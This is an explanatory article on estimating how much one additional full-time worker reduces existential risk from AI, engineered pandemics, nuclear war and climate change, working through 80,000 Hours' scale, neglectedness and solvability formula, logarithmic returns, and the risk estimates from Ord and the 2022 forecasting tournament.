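# Comparing the marginal value of one more full-time worker across AI, biotechnology, nuclear and climate risk

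## What does it mean to compare one more worker across four risks?

Advanced AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change could each kill a large part of humanity, and some researchers give each of them at least a small chance of causing human extinction. Someone who is free to work on any of these risks might ask where a year of work would lower the danger most. Researchers who set priorities among global problems try to answer this by estimating, for each risk, how far the chance of catastrophe would fall if one more full-time worker joined those already working on it.

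*How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a chapter of a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, defines the most "pressing" problems as those where an extra year of work would have the greatest impact. The worst risk may not be the most pressing in this sense, because an extra person may achieve little on a huge problem if plenty of people already work on it or nobody knows what that person should do.

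### What counts as a catastrophe, and as a reduction

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, such as a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover. A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large part of humanity, whether or not civilisation recovers. A war that killed 2 billion of the roughly 8 billion people alive and left the rest to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, while a pandemic that killed everyone would be both. "Existential catastrophe" has a fairly settled meaning among scholars, but "global catastrophe" lacks a single crisp definition, according to the research review *Extinction of the human species*. Two estimates of "global catastrophic risk" may therefore refer to quite different death tolls.

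The choice between the two terms affects the comparison before anyone makes any estimates. Suppose a diplomat spends a career making that 2-billion-death war less likely. The achievement could be enormous if we count lives saved, but if we count only existential catastrophes averted, it matters only to the extent that the war might have ended in extinction or permanent collapse. Much of the harm that people fear from nuclear war and climate change is recoverable, so work on them will probably look weaker in a comparison that counts only existential catastrophes.

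A reduction in risk can also be absolute or relative. If the chance of a catastrophe falls from 10% to 9%, the absolute reduction is one percentage point and the relative reduction is a tenth. A tenth of a 1% risk is only 0.1 percentage points. Estimates of how much good extra effort would do usually start out as relative reductions ("this would remove a twentieth of the problem"), but comparing risks requires absolute ones. The phrase "cuts the risk by 5%" can mean either, so a 20% risk could fall to 19% or to 15%.

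One person's effect on any of these risks is tiny, which makes percentages awkward to read, so some writers count in microdooms instead. Averting one microdoom means lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by one in a million in absolute terms, for example from 10% to 9.9999%. One percentage point is 10,000 microdooms.

### What counts as one worker

Labour is usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full-time, or part-time work that adds up to the same amount, such as two people each working half the week. One FTE for one year is a worker-year, and a career is the sum of a person's worker-years. If each worker-year averted half a microdoom, a 30-year career would avert 15. Two estimates based on the same assumptions could therefore differ by a factor of 30 if one covered a year and the other a career.

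The assumed length of a career can differ more than tenfold between estimates. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save?* uses 40 years. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money), uses 3.6. Its author, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, expected to graduate in May 2029 and assumed that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, would arrive around 2033. The student reasoned that a safety researcher's work after that would be either unnecessary or too late. The student also discounted the early years, because beginners produce less research than the average member of a field, and so counted the whole career as about 1.7 average researcher-years.

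### The average worker and the next one

The distinction between marginal and average effect causes the most trouble. Someone choosing a job needs to know the marginal effect, which is the difference made by adding one more worker to a field. The average effect is what the field achieves divided by the number of people already in it.

Suppose 1,000 people together lower a risk by 10 percentage points, or 100,000 microdooms, an average of 100 each. If 500 people would have lowered it by 8 points, the second 500 added only 2 points, or 40 microdooms each, and the 1,001st person would presumably add less than that. A commenter raised this objection to *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, another forum post. The post assumed a 10% chance that researchers would avert an AI disaster, in the scenarios where their work could plausibly matter, and divided that chance by the expected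 number of researchers. The commenter argued that 500 people would surely have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have, so the division overstated what a newcomer could add.

Medicine has data that show how large the gap can be. A former UK doctor, writing for 80,000 Hours, first divided medicine's estimated contribution to health by the number of doctors and got about 70 lives saved per career. The author then compared countries by their number of doctors and their burden of disease, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which are years of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The burden falls steeply between zero and about 50 doctors per 100,000 people, then almost levels off. The UK has about 300. On the fitted curve, adding a 301st doctor per 100,000 people reduces the annual loss from 26,678 DALYs to 26,673. The extra doctor therefore averts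 five DALYs a year, or 200 over a 40-year career. At 30 DALYs to a life, that is about seven lives, compared with 70 by the first method.

(The curve that yields these figures is 500,000 / (8.96 + *D*) + 25,060, where *D* is the number of doctors per 100,000; the article's footnote has 50,000 in the numerator, apparently a slip. By the same curve, a doctor who joined when there were only 50 per 100,000 would avert about 140 DALYs a year.)

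Seven was still too high. Richer countries have more doctors but are also healthier for other reasons, and when the author adjusted for wealth, education and similar factors, the effect fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. Nurses and laboratory staff also deserve part of the credit. Finally, medical schools have a roughly fixed number of places, so if one applicant stays away, another usually takes the place. This last correction accounts for replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same work. The author's final guess was one or two lives per career.

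So the natural first calculation was too high by a factor of between 35 and 70, even though medicine has health statistics from nearly every country. Nobody has a comparable dataset for AI or nuclear risk. Dividing a field's whole achievement by its headcount is the same mistake there, but the size of the error may differ because these fields are much younger or smaller than medicine, and an extra worker may still add more.

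### Why the largest risk need not be the best one to join

Diminishing returns like these are why one more worker can achieve more on a smaller risk than on a larger one. 80,000 Hours considers it most plausible that each doubling of effort on a problem brings the same gain. If so, one more person achieves roughly a tenth as much on a problem with ten times the resources.

Imagine two risks. Risk A has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and 10,000 people are making a career of preventing it. Risk B has a tenth of that chance, 1%, but only a hundredth as many people, 100, work on it. If doubling the workforce would remove a tenth of either risk, it would take 10,000 extra careers to reduce A by one percentage point and 100 to reduce B by a tenth of a point.

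| Invented case | Chance of catastrophe | Careers already devoted to it | Share of the risk that a doubling removes | Microdooms averted per added career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 10% | 10,000 | one tenth | 1 |
| Risk B | 1% | 100 | one tenth | 10 |
| Risk B, harder to reduce | 1% | 100 | one hundredth | 1 |
| Risk B, very hard to reduce | 1% | 100 | one thousandth | 0.1 |

The last column shows the average gain per newcomer. The first newcomer would achieve somewhat more than the average, but by the same proportion in every row, so the comparison holds. A person who joins B achieves ten times as much as one who joins A, even though A is by far the greater danger.

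The lower rows show how much this comparison depends on assuming that both risks respond equally well to extra work. One more worker is equally valuable on either risk if doubling the effort on B would remove only a hundredth of it, and much more valuable on A if doubling would remove only a thousandth. A risk sometimes has few workers because there is little for them to do. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of research into the causes of ageing, which few institutes pursue, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard. An estimate therefore has to combine the size of a risk, the effort already going into it and the share of the risk that more effort would remove.

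### Who makes the estimates, and for what

Most of the published estimates come from a small circle of organisations connected with effective altruism. 80,000 Hours uses them for career advice. It looks for the problems on which one more person would do the most good, given the work others are already doing, and has ranked AI and catastrophic pandemics at the top since 2016. In April 2025 it decided to concentrate on the transition to artificial general intelligence, and it no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI. Its views on those problems are based mainly on past research, so its figures for nuclear war or climate change may be older than the AI figures they are compared with.

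Grant-makers face a similar problem with dollars instead of years of labour. The leading one in this area is Coefficient Giving (2025), which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and has directed more than $4 billion, mostly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It chooses causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, which are much the same three factors. But it makes limited use of formal calculation when choosing individual grants to reduce catastrophic risks. Goals such as making a bioterrorist disaster less likely are very hard to measure, so it relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison.

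Researchers have supplied much of the method. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at the University of Oxford, helped 80,000 Hours develop its quantitative framework from a version created by Coefficient Giving. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, built a software tool that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Its developers found that much of a project's expected value came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs, even for some fairly straightforward projects. Individual forum authors often publish the most explicit calculations because they have their own decisions to make. The Pennsylvania student, for example, was choosing between AI safety and a career in business with large donations to charity.

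These sources are not all independent of each other. 80,000 Hours draws on research and advice from Coefficient Giving and has named Open Philanthropy as its largest funder. If 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving agree on a ranking, that is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated organizations would be.

### Judgements, not measurements

No one has measured how much one more worker lowers any of these four risks, and it is hard to see how anyone could. No existential catastrophe has happened, so there is no rate to compare before and after a field grew, and nobody can rerun the century with one fewer biosecurity researcher. The estimates are structured judgements. Someone breaks the question into parts, guesses a value for each, and multiplies the values.

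Some of the guesses rest on little evidence. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* assumes that each doubling of AI safety research effort gives a 5% relative reduction in risk. The student who wrote it said of this effect that "nobody has measured it empirically", and took the figure from the bottom of a range that a forum commenter had once suggested. Another commenter thought the research might even increase risk, because some past safety research may have done harm by making AI easier to commercialise. The post also attributed a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe to Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, but a member of the group pointed out that its actual figure, from 2022, was 25%. The student left the post up with a warning that other numbers in it were probably wrong too.

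More careful authors claim little precision. The philosopher Toby Ord's well-known probabilities for existential risks, published in his book *The Precipice*, are meant to show "the right order of magnitude", as quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. 80,000 Hours tells readers that an estimate of a problem's size only needs to be within a factor of ten. When it compares its own overall scores, it is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on when the scores imply at least a hundredfold difference, and treats a gap of about thirtyfold or less as more of a close call.

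Crude figures can still be useful if the true differences are large enough. 80,000 Hours believes that extra work on the most pressing problems can be 100 to 1,000 times more valuable than extra work on familiar causes such as education in rich countries, and a tenfold error would not reverse a ranking with a gap that large. But that gap is between the top of its list and causes far below. The value of an extra worker might easily differ by less than a factor of five between two of the four risks, and then a tenfold error in a single input would be enough to put them in the wrong order.

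## How is the effect of one more worker calculated?

80,000 Hours estimates the effect of one extra worker from three inputs, which it calls scale (the size of the risk), neglectedness (how little effort it receives) and solvability (the share of the risk that more effort would remove). It defines each as a fraction so that multiplying them gives the effect.

### Three fractions and how they cancel

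Hardly anyone could say directly how much good the next worker on a problem will do, so 80,000 Hours breaks the quantity up:

good done / extra worker = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort / extra worker)

"Share of problem solved" is the denominator of one fraction and the numerator of the next, so it cancels. "Proportional increase in effort" cancels in the same way, which leaves good done per extra worker.

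For an existential risk, solving the whole problem would remove the whole probability of catastrophe, *r*, so scale is simply *r*. A doubling is a 100% increase in effort, so solvability is the share solved per doubling, *s*. One worker who joins *N* others raises the effort by 1/*N*, which is the neglectedness term. So:

risk removed per extra worker ≈ *r* × *s* / *N*

If a risk has a 2% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, 500 people work on it, and doubling their number would remove 5% of that risk, then one extra worker reduces the chance of catastrophe by 0.02 × 0.05 / 500, which is two in a million, or two microdooms.

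80,000 Hours scored solvability qualitatively until 2017, when it redefined it as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. The change made the model "mathematically clean", according to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, but the scores remained difficult to assign.

In its current version, 80,000 Hours measures present effort by the year but does not specify how long the imagined doubling would last. If 500 extra people would take 30 years to remove 5% of the risk, then two microdooms is the effect of a 30-year career, but if they would take one year, it is the effect of a single worker-year. An estimator has to choose a duration and set *s* to match.

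### From a doubling to a single worker

The formula above gives the average gain per newcomer during a doubling, but someone choosing a job today needs to know the gain from the first newcomer.

Under logarithmic returns every doubling removes the same amount of risk, *r* × *s*. A field that grows from *N* workers to *M* has doubled log₂(*M*/*N*) times, so the growth removes

*r* × *s* × log₂(*M*/*N*) = *r* × *s* × ln(*M*/*N*) / ln 2

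where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of ln *M* is 1/*M*, so when *M* is still equal to *N*, one more worker removes about

*r* × *s* / (*N* × ln 2)

Since ln 2 is about 0.69, this estimate is 1.44 times the simpler one. In the example with 500 workers, the first newcomer averts about 2.9 microdooms and the 500th newcomer about 1.4, with an average of 2. The correction is the same for every risk, so it cannot change how the risks rank.

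(Strictly, 80,000 Hours defines solvability as a share of the *remaining* problem. If each doubling removes 5% of whatever risk is left, the gains shrink a little each time, whereas equal gains of 5% would abolish the risk after 20 doublings. For the next worker the difference is trivial: *s* becomes −ln(1 − *s*), which is 5.13% instead of 5%.)

### Why each doubling might bring the same gain

Much of the case for logarithmic returns comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked on these questions at the Future of Humanity Institute. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* imagines a problem that stays entirely unsolved until people have put in a certain amount of work, and is then solved completely. For some problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, nobody knows that amount even to the nearest power of ten. Cotton-Barratt suggests a rough test for this degree of ignorance: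 no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing the amount of work required.

Someone who knows that little could reasonably give every doubling within a plausible range the same probability. Suppose the problem would take between 100 and 1 million worker-years to solve. That range covers four tenfold increases, so each has a 25% chance of containing the required amount, and each doubling has about a 7.5% chance. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 worker-years is then as likely to solve the problem as going from 100,000 to 200,000, although the second step takes a hundred times as much work.

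In general, if the range runs from *x* to *y*, the chance of success within the first *z* units of work is ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*). The chance that the next unit brings success is the slope of that curve, 1 / (*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)). If a field has done *z* units of work without success, it can rule out the easier possibilities, so the chance becomes 1 / (*z* × ln(*y*/*z*)). This is still roughly inversely proportional to the work already done.

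In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) turned this probability into a benefit of *k* × *B* / *z*, where *B* is the value of having the solution a year sooner, *z* is past effort, and *k* measures how easy the problem might be to solve. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three-factor formula, and took the match as some evidence that the formula is sound. This evidence seems fairly weak, because the division by *z* follows directly from spreading the probability evenly over doublings.

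The expected share of a problem solved by each doubling of total effort is *k* ln 2. Here *k* equals *p* / ln(*y*/*z*), where *z* is the effort so far and *p* is the chance of success by the time total effort reaches *y*. If a problem has an even chance of being solved by the time people have done 1,000 times as much work as they have so far, a doubling should solve about 5% of it in expectation. The figure is 7.5% for 100 times as much work and 2.5% for a million times, so a ten-thousandfold difference between estimates of difficulty changes the share solved per doubling only threefold.

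*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 forum post, similarly argues that most problems worth considering fall within a hundredfold range of tractability. Its baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of effort. Under logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the present effort, to reach the same 10%. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved by one doubling, and such opportunities are rare.

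This calculation does not apply to some problems. A perpetual motion machine is probably impossible, so *p* is close to zero. Nobody will send people to other stars soon, however much help arrives this year. Teleportation may or may not be possible, but there is no research plan for an extra researcher to work on.

Catastrophic risks rarely involve just one problem, and *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) extends the argument to fields with many separate problems. For example, a field might have about equal numbers of problems that take 10, 100 and 1,000 worker-years each, with the harder ones no more valuable on average. If people solve the easy ones first, each tenfold increase in effort produces about the same number of new solutions.

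Some data fit this pattern. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had accumulated at a steady rate while the resources devoted to them grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern, although Cotton-Barratt is unsure whether this is only because the easy discoveries have already been made. Neither example involves preventing a catastrophe, and risk may not fall steadily even if discoveries are made at a steady rate. Logarithmic returns are a reasonable starting assumption for the four risks when someone knows little about a field's structure.

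### Where returns fall more slowly, or rise

Young fields may not follow the logarithmic pattern. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields but followed a square root in new ones. (A count of good researchers may be a poor measure of progress, as Cotton-Barratt points out.)

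Grant-makers do not always use logarithms either. Coefficient Giving, under its old name of Open Philanthropy, tended to treat returns to grant-making as logarithmic by default. But it used a gentler curve for GiveWell, which recommends charities, according to *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*. On that curve the value of an extra dollar falls with the 0.375th power of spending. The choice of curve matters a great deal once fields differ in size by a factor of 100:

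| How total progress depends on effort | Value of the next unit after effort doubles | Value after effort grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 50% of its former value | 1% |
| Square root | 71% | 10% |
| Open Philanthropy's curve for GiveWell | 77% | 18% |
| Proportional | 100% | 100% |

The last row applies to work like clearing a heap of rubbish, where each hired hand removes about as much as the one before.

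Returns can also rise as spending grows. When COVID-19 appeared, raising total spending on a vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing directly, because neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people. A commenter on the 2022 post used this example to argue that we should assume logarithmic returns only when we don't know how a problem is structured. An early $1 million might still be valuable if it attracted later money, but in this case the later money was coming anyway. Another commenter looked for organisations to fund that were working on adaptation to extreme heat and found none. In such a field, the first few people may have to build institutions before anyone else can be useful.

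80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase at very small scales, but thinks this is more likely within an organisation than across a whole problem area. For example, the tenth employee of a new institute may well add more than the second, but the ten-thousandth person working on a global risk is less likely to add more than the thousandth.

### The scoring tables

80,000 Hours turns each factor into points, and every two points mean a factor of ten. Adding points on such a scale is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. The three scales fit together like this:

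| Points | Scale: fall in extinction risk if the problem were solved | Neglectedness: effort per year | Solvability: share solved by a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | | |
| 14 | 1% | | |
| 12 | 0.1% | 1 worker or $100,000 | |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10 workers or $1 million | |
| 8 | 0.001% | 100 workers or $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 1,000 workers or $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | 10,000 workers or $1 billion | 1% |
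| 2 | 0.000001% | 100,000 workers or $10 billion | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | 1 million workers or $100 billion | 0.01% |

The percentages in the scale column are absolute reductions. 80,000 Hours also provides columns for economic output, the incomes of the world's poorest 2 billion people and years of healthy life, so that it can score problems other than extinction. If a problem fits several columns, 80,000 Hours uses the score from the one where the effect is largest.

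To convert a total into the effect of one person, start from the highest possible score. A problem with 16, 12 and 8 points has a total of 36. It involves a 10% risk and a single worker, and a doubling of effort would solve it completely. One more worker doubles the effort and so removes the entire 10%. Every two points fewer divide this effect by ten:

| Total score | Factors of ten below the maximum | Fall in existential risk from one extra person | In microdooms |
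|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 28 | 4 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 24 | 6 | 0.00001% | 0.1 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.0000001% | 0.001 |

80,000 Hours publishes the same figures for 28, 24 and 20 points, so its conversion follows from its three tables. It uses the simpler formula without the ln 2 correction, which would add about a third of a point to every score. 80,000 Hours calls the converted figures "extremely approximate" and prefers to use scores only for comparing one problem with another.

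A hypothetical risk with a 1% chance of causing extinction gets 14 points for scale. A hundred people work on it full-time, which would give it 8 points for neglectedness, but the field also has expensive laboratories and spends $100 million a year, which corresponds to 6 points. 80,000 Hours uses the lower score because spending captures most of the resources. If doubling the effort would remove a tenth of the risk, solvability adds another 6. The total is 26, midway between 28 and 24, so one extra person averts one microdoom. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 0.01 × 0.1 / 1,000 is one in a million, where 1,000 is the number of workers if the laboratories are counted as extra staff.

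If the scorer had looked only at the headcount, the total would have been 28 and the effect ten times as large. The rule about money is easy to misapply, and 80,000 Hours seems to have misapplied it in its own example. It gives a score of 4 to a problem with 1,000 full-time workers and $10 billion of spending a year, but in its table $10 billion corresponds to a score of 2. This two-point difference changes the final estimate by a factor of ten.

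The neglectedness column also equates one worker with $100,000 of spending a year, whatever people in the field really cost. If a field spends $300,000 per worker, it looks three times as crowded when scored by spending as when scored by headcount, which lowers its score by about one point. A scorer who uses headcount for one risk and spending for another could accidentally introduce a difference of this size.

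Rounding matters too. One point is a factor of about 3.2, so rounding each of the three scores to the nearest whole number can shift the result by more than a factor of five if all the errors point the same way. And 80,000 Hours warns that its yardsticks for scale no longer fully match its thinking, although it stands by the broad approach. (It has a separate score for personal fit, which describes the worker and not the problem.)

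### Whose work counts as present effort

80,000 Hours counts only direct effort, meaning the work of people who are consciously trying to solve the problem, because indirect effort is hard to measure and even harder to weight by its usefulness. This leaves out, for example, medical researchers who study cancer or the immune system and may learn something about ageing in the process. 80,000 Hours thinks most progress against ageing probably comes from such indirect effort.

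Counting only direct work can make some problems look far more neglected than they are, but a lower solvability estimate offsets this. If 100 people work directly on a risk, indirect work elsewhere might be equivalent to another 900. Suppose doubling all of this effort would remove 10% of the risk. Doubling only the direct part would raise the total from 1,000 to 1,100, which under logarithmic returns would remove about 1.4%. An estimator can therefore use 1.4% with 100 workers or 10% with 1,000 and get almost the same effect per extra worker.

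Combining 10% with 100 workers would overstate the effect tenfold. An estimator could easily make this mistake by counting a field's specialists and taking a typical solvability figure from elsewhere.

Future effort is harder to account for. A small field may be about to grow, in which case others would soon have done much of a newcomer's work anyway. 80,000 Hours has no general method for this and advises scorers to consider likely future resources as well as current ones.

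### Does neglectedness deserve so much weight?

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum have argued that the method relies too heavily on how many people already work on a problem. One of their objections is that the proportional increase in effort cancels out of the formula, so it adds no information and could be replaced by any other quantity. That is true, but the formula is split to make estimating easier, which works only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. For example, people may have some sense of what twice as many researchers would achieve, but almost none of what the 1,001st would.

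The critics also point out that diminishing returns are an empirical claim, and that returns could diminish at very different rates in different fields. Building a sound system of global governance takes vastly more work than eliminating one parasitic disease, so a thousand people would use up the best opportunities much more slowly. Early workers may also spend years learning which projects are worthwhile, making their successors more productive. Some existing effort may be wasted. For example, some climate campaigners promote nuclear power and others oppose it, and both count as working on climate change even if their efforts cancel out. The critics therefore object to treating the US government's direct spending on climate change, which 80,000 Hours once put at about $8 billion a year, as a reason in itself to work on something else.

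All of these facts can enter the formula through solvability. If a newcomer could redirect badly spent money, a doubling of good effort would achieve more, and *s* should be higher. The criticism is strongest when an estimator knows too little to make this adjustment and gives every field the same *s*, so that headcount determines the ranking. A hundredfold difference in headcount then becomes a hundredfold difference in value only because the formula assumes logarithmic returns; with square-root returns, the difference in value would be tenfold. Cotton-Barratt's finding that solvability varies little appears to support using the same *s* for every field, but that finding also depends on returns being roughly logarithmic.

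Even when a problem yields no benefit until it is solved, as with a vaccine, the expected value of an extra hour of work can fall as the hours accumulate. This happens when people do not know even the order of magnitude of the hours needed. Each further hour then adds proportionally less to the total, so it is less likely to be the one that completes the vaccine. The objection that every hour is equally valuable would be right if people knew how many hours the vaccine needed.

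If a field had no workers, the formula would divide by zero and give an infinite result. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1 million a year goes to any problem unless a thorough search has shown otherwise. Cotton-Barratt's model has a similar limit, since it applies only from the point where a solution first becomes plausible.

80,000 Hours agrees that neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for it. For example, it believes that society cares far too little about future generations, and that this leaves good opportunities for anyone who cares more.

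Loose definitions make things worse because they let an evaluator count neglectedness several times. According to a forum post on the important/neglected/tractable framework, an evaluator may call a problem important because nobody has dealt with it, tractable because nobody has tried the promising approaches, and then neglected as well. The quantitative definitions prevent this if evaluators stick to them.

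Some critics would drop the three factors and estimate the effects of particular projects directly. 80,000 Hours considers this sensible where good data exist, as they do for many health programmes. But direct estimates are extremely hard to make for original research, because nobody knows how long a discovery will take, and for political advocacy, because circumstances keep changing. Much of the work on the four risks falls into these two categories.

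### Narrow problems and broad ones

A problem's score also depends on how broadly someone defines it. "Combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an unusually promising part of global health. 80,000 Hours sees nothing wrong with this, but warns that comparing a narrow problem with a broad one can mislead. It also warns that a motivated person could make almost any problem look better or worse by redefining it.

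Narrowing a problem does not by itself change the value of an extra worker. Suppose 1,000 people work on a 2% risk, and 50 of them work on laboratory accidents, which account for a twentieth of that risk. The accident problem has a twentieth of the scale and a twentieth of the workers, so if both problems respond equally well to extra effort, the formula gives the same result for each. If only ten people worked on accidents, the narrower problem would score five times as high. That higher score would be correct, because an extra worker would achieve more there than on the average part of the risk.

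The error is to draw one boundary for the risk and another for the headcount. Someone who divides the 2% risk by the 50 accident specialists overstates the effect of an extra worker twentyfold. *ITN 201*, a 2025 forum post on rough calculations of this type, lists this mistake among its pitfalls, along with defining a problem so broadly that much of it is beyond anyone's control. Both mistakes are easy to make with AI risk. A probability of catastrophe may cover every way AI could go wrong, including wars and dictatorships, while the headcount covers only technical safety researchers, who could do little about either.

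## How large is each risk, and what share of the total is it?

Any estimate of what one more worker would achieve starts from the probability that the risk ends in catastrophe. If the probabilities for AI and nuclear war come from different people, the gap between them partly reflects how pessimistic each person is. It is safer to use sources that estimate several risks on the same scale, such as Toby Ord's table in *The Precipice* (2020) and a large forecasting tournament held in 2022.

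### Ord's table

Ord's chances of an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years appear in 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*:

| Cause | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
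| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Environmental damage apart from climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Pandemics of natural origin | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the AI figure is the product of two guesses. Ord gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2120 and a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it arrives.

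Ord gives these figures only as orders of magnitude, so each can be off by a factor of about three in either direction. The threefold gap between AI and engineered pandemics could disappear or reverse, and the equal figures for nuclear war and climate change don't show that the two risks are equal. Errors of that size would not close the hundredfold gap between AI and nuclear war.

The separate chances add up to about 19%, which is more than 1 in 6. But Shulman and Thornley point out that each of Ord's figures assumes that no other cause has destroyed humanity's potential first. The right way to combine them is to multiply the chances of surviving each one. If the risks are independent, humanity has about an 82% chance of surviving them all, which leaves an 18% chance of catastrophe, close enough to 1 in 6 for such rounded figures.

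80,000 Hours expects estimates like Ord's to be too high, because people who study existential risks usually chose the subject believing the risks were serious.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports on a tournament meant to avoid the bias of any single author. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts from June to October 2022. The superforecasters had earned that title by accurately forecasting short-run questions. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, as well as general existential risk researchers. Participants wrote down their forecasts and reasons, then spent months discussing and revising them in teams.

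The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so it used a method called reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Each forecaster also predicted what other superforecasters and experts would say, and scored higher the closer those predictions were to the actual answers they gave. The institute also awarded prizes for good written arguments.

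The institute asked about catastrophic and extinction-level pandemics only in surveys before and after the main tournament, because a debate about how to cause one might spread dangerous ideas. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that 73 superforecasters and only seven biorisk experts completed the second survey. By comparison, 88 superforecasters, about 30 AI experts and 13 nuclear experts answered the main questions on AI and nuclear risk.

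These are the median forecasts for 2100, with each specialist figure coming from experts in that particular risk:

| Cause | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.85% |
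| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

The specialist figures in the last row cover experts from all fields and come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Although participants forecast how much the planet would warm, the breakdown does not list climate change.

Superforecasters and experts disagreed about whether engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons are more likely to cause extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely to do so, while the biorisk experts' median for engineered pathogens was nearly double the nuclear experts' median for nuclear weapons. Both groups ranked nuclear weapons above engineered pathogens as a cause of catastrophe.

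The swap is fragile because it depends on comparing seven biorisk experts with different people judging a different field. Williams writes that every group, including the specialists, considered biological risk the least likely of the three to cause extinction, which does not fit the medians of 1% and 0.55%. However, the superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold between the first survey and the second, and their earlier answer would have put pathogens roughly level with nuclear war.

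### AI's share, and everyone else's

Each risk's share is its figure divided by the same source's total. The table also includes a 2008 survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk, listed in Aird's (2020) database of risk estimates. Their median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 5% from superintelligent AI, 2% from the single biggest engineered pandemic, 1% from nuclear wars and 19% overall.

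| Who is asked, and about what | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war | Climate change | AI's share if only AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: existential catastrophe | 60% | 20% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 74% |
| 2008 conference: extinction | 26% | 11% | 5% | – | 63% |
| Superforecasters: extinction | 38% | 1% | 7% | – | 82% |
| Specialists: extinction | 50% | 17% | 9% | – | 66% |
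| Superforecasters: catastrophe | 24% | 9% | 44% | – | 31% |
| Specialists: catastrophe | 60% | 15% | 40% | – | 52% |

The shares in a row do not add up to 100%. Forecasters in the tournament estimated the total separately, and the medians of separate estimates need not add up even when each person's own answers do. The superforecasters' extinction figures for the three named risks add up to less than half of their total, while the specialists' catastrophe figures add up to 115% of theirs. About a third of Ord's total comes from unforeseen and other human-made risks, which have no column here.

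AI ranks first in every row about extinction or existential catastrophe. Its share of the total ranges from 26% to 60%, but much of that spread comes from how much risk people assign to other causes. If we count only AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, AI's share is always between 63% and 82%. Forecasters disagree about which of the other two is larger. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about 33 times that from nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters put nuclear war seven times higher.

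Only these ratios matter for ranking the risks against each other. Ord's AI figure is 26 times the superforecasters', but someone who used either source consistently would still start with AI well ahead. The absolute sizes matter when comparing work on these risks with work on other problems, such as malaria.

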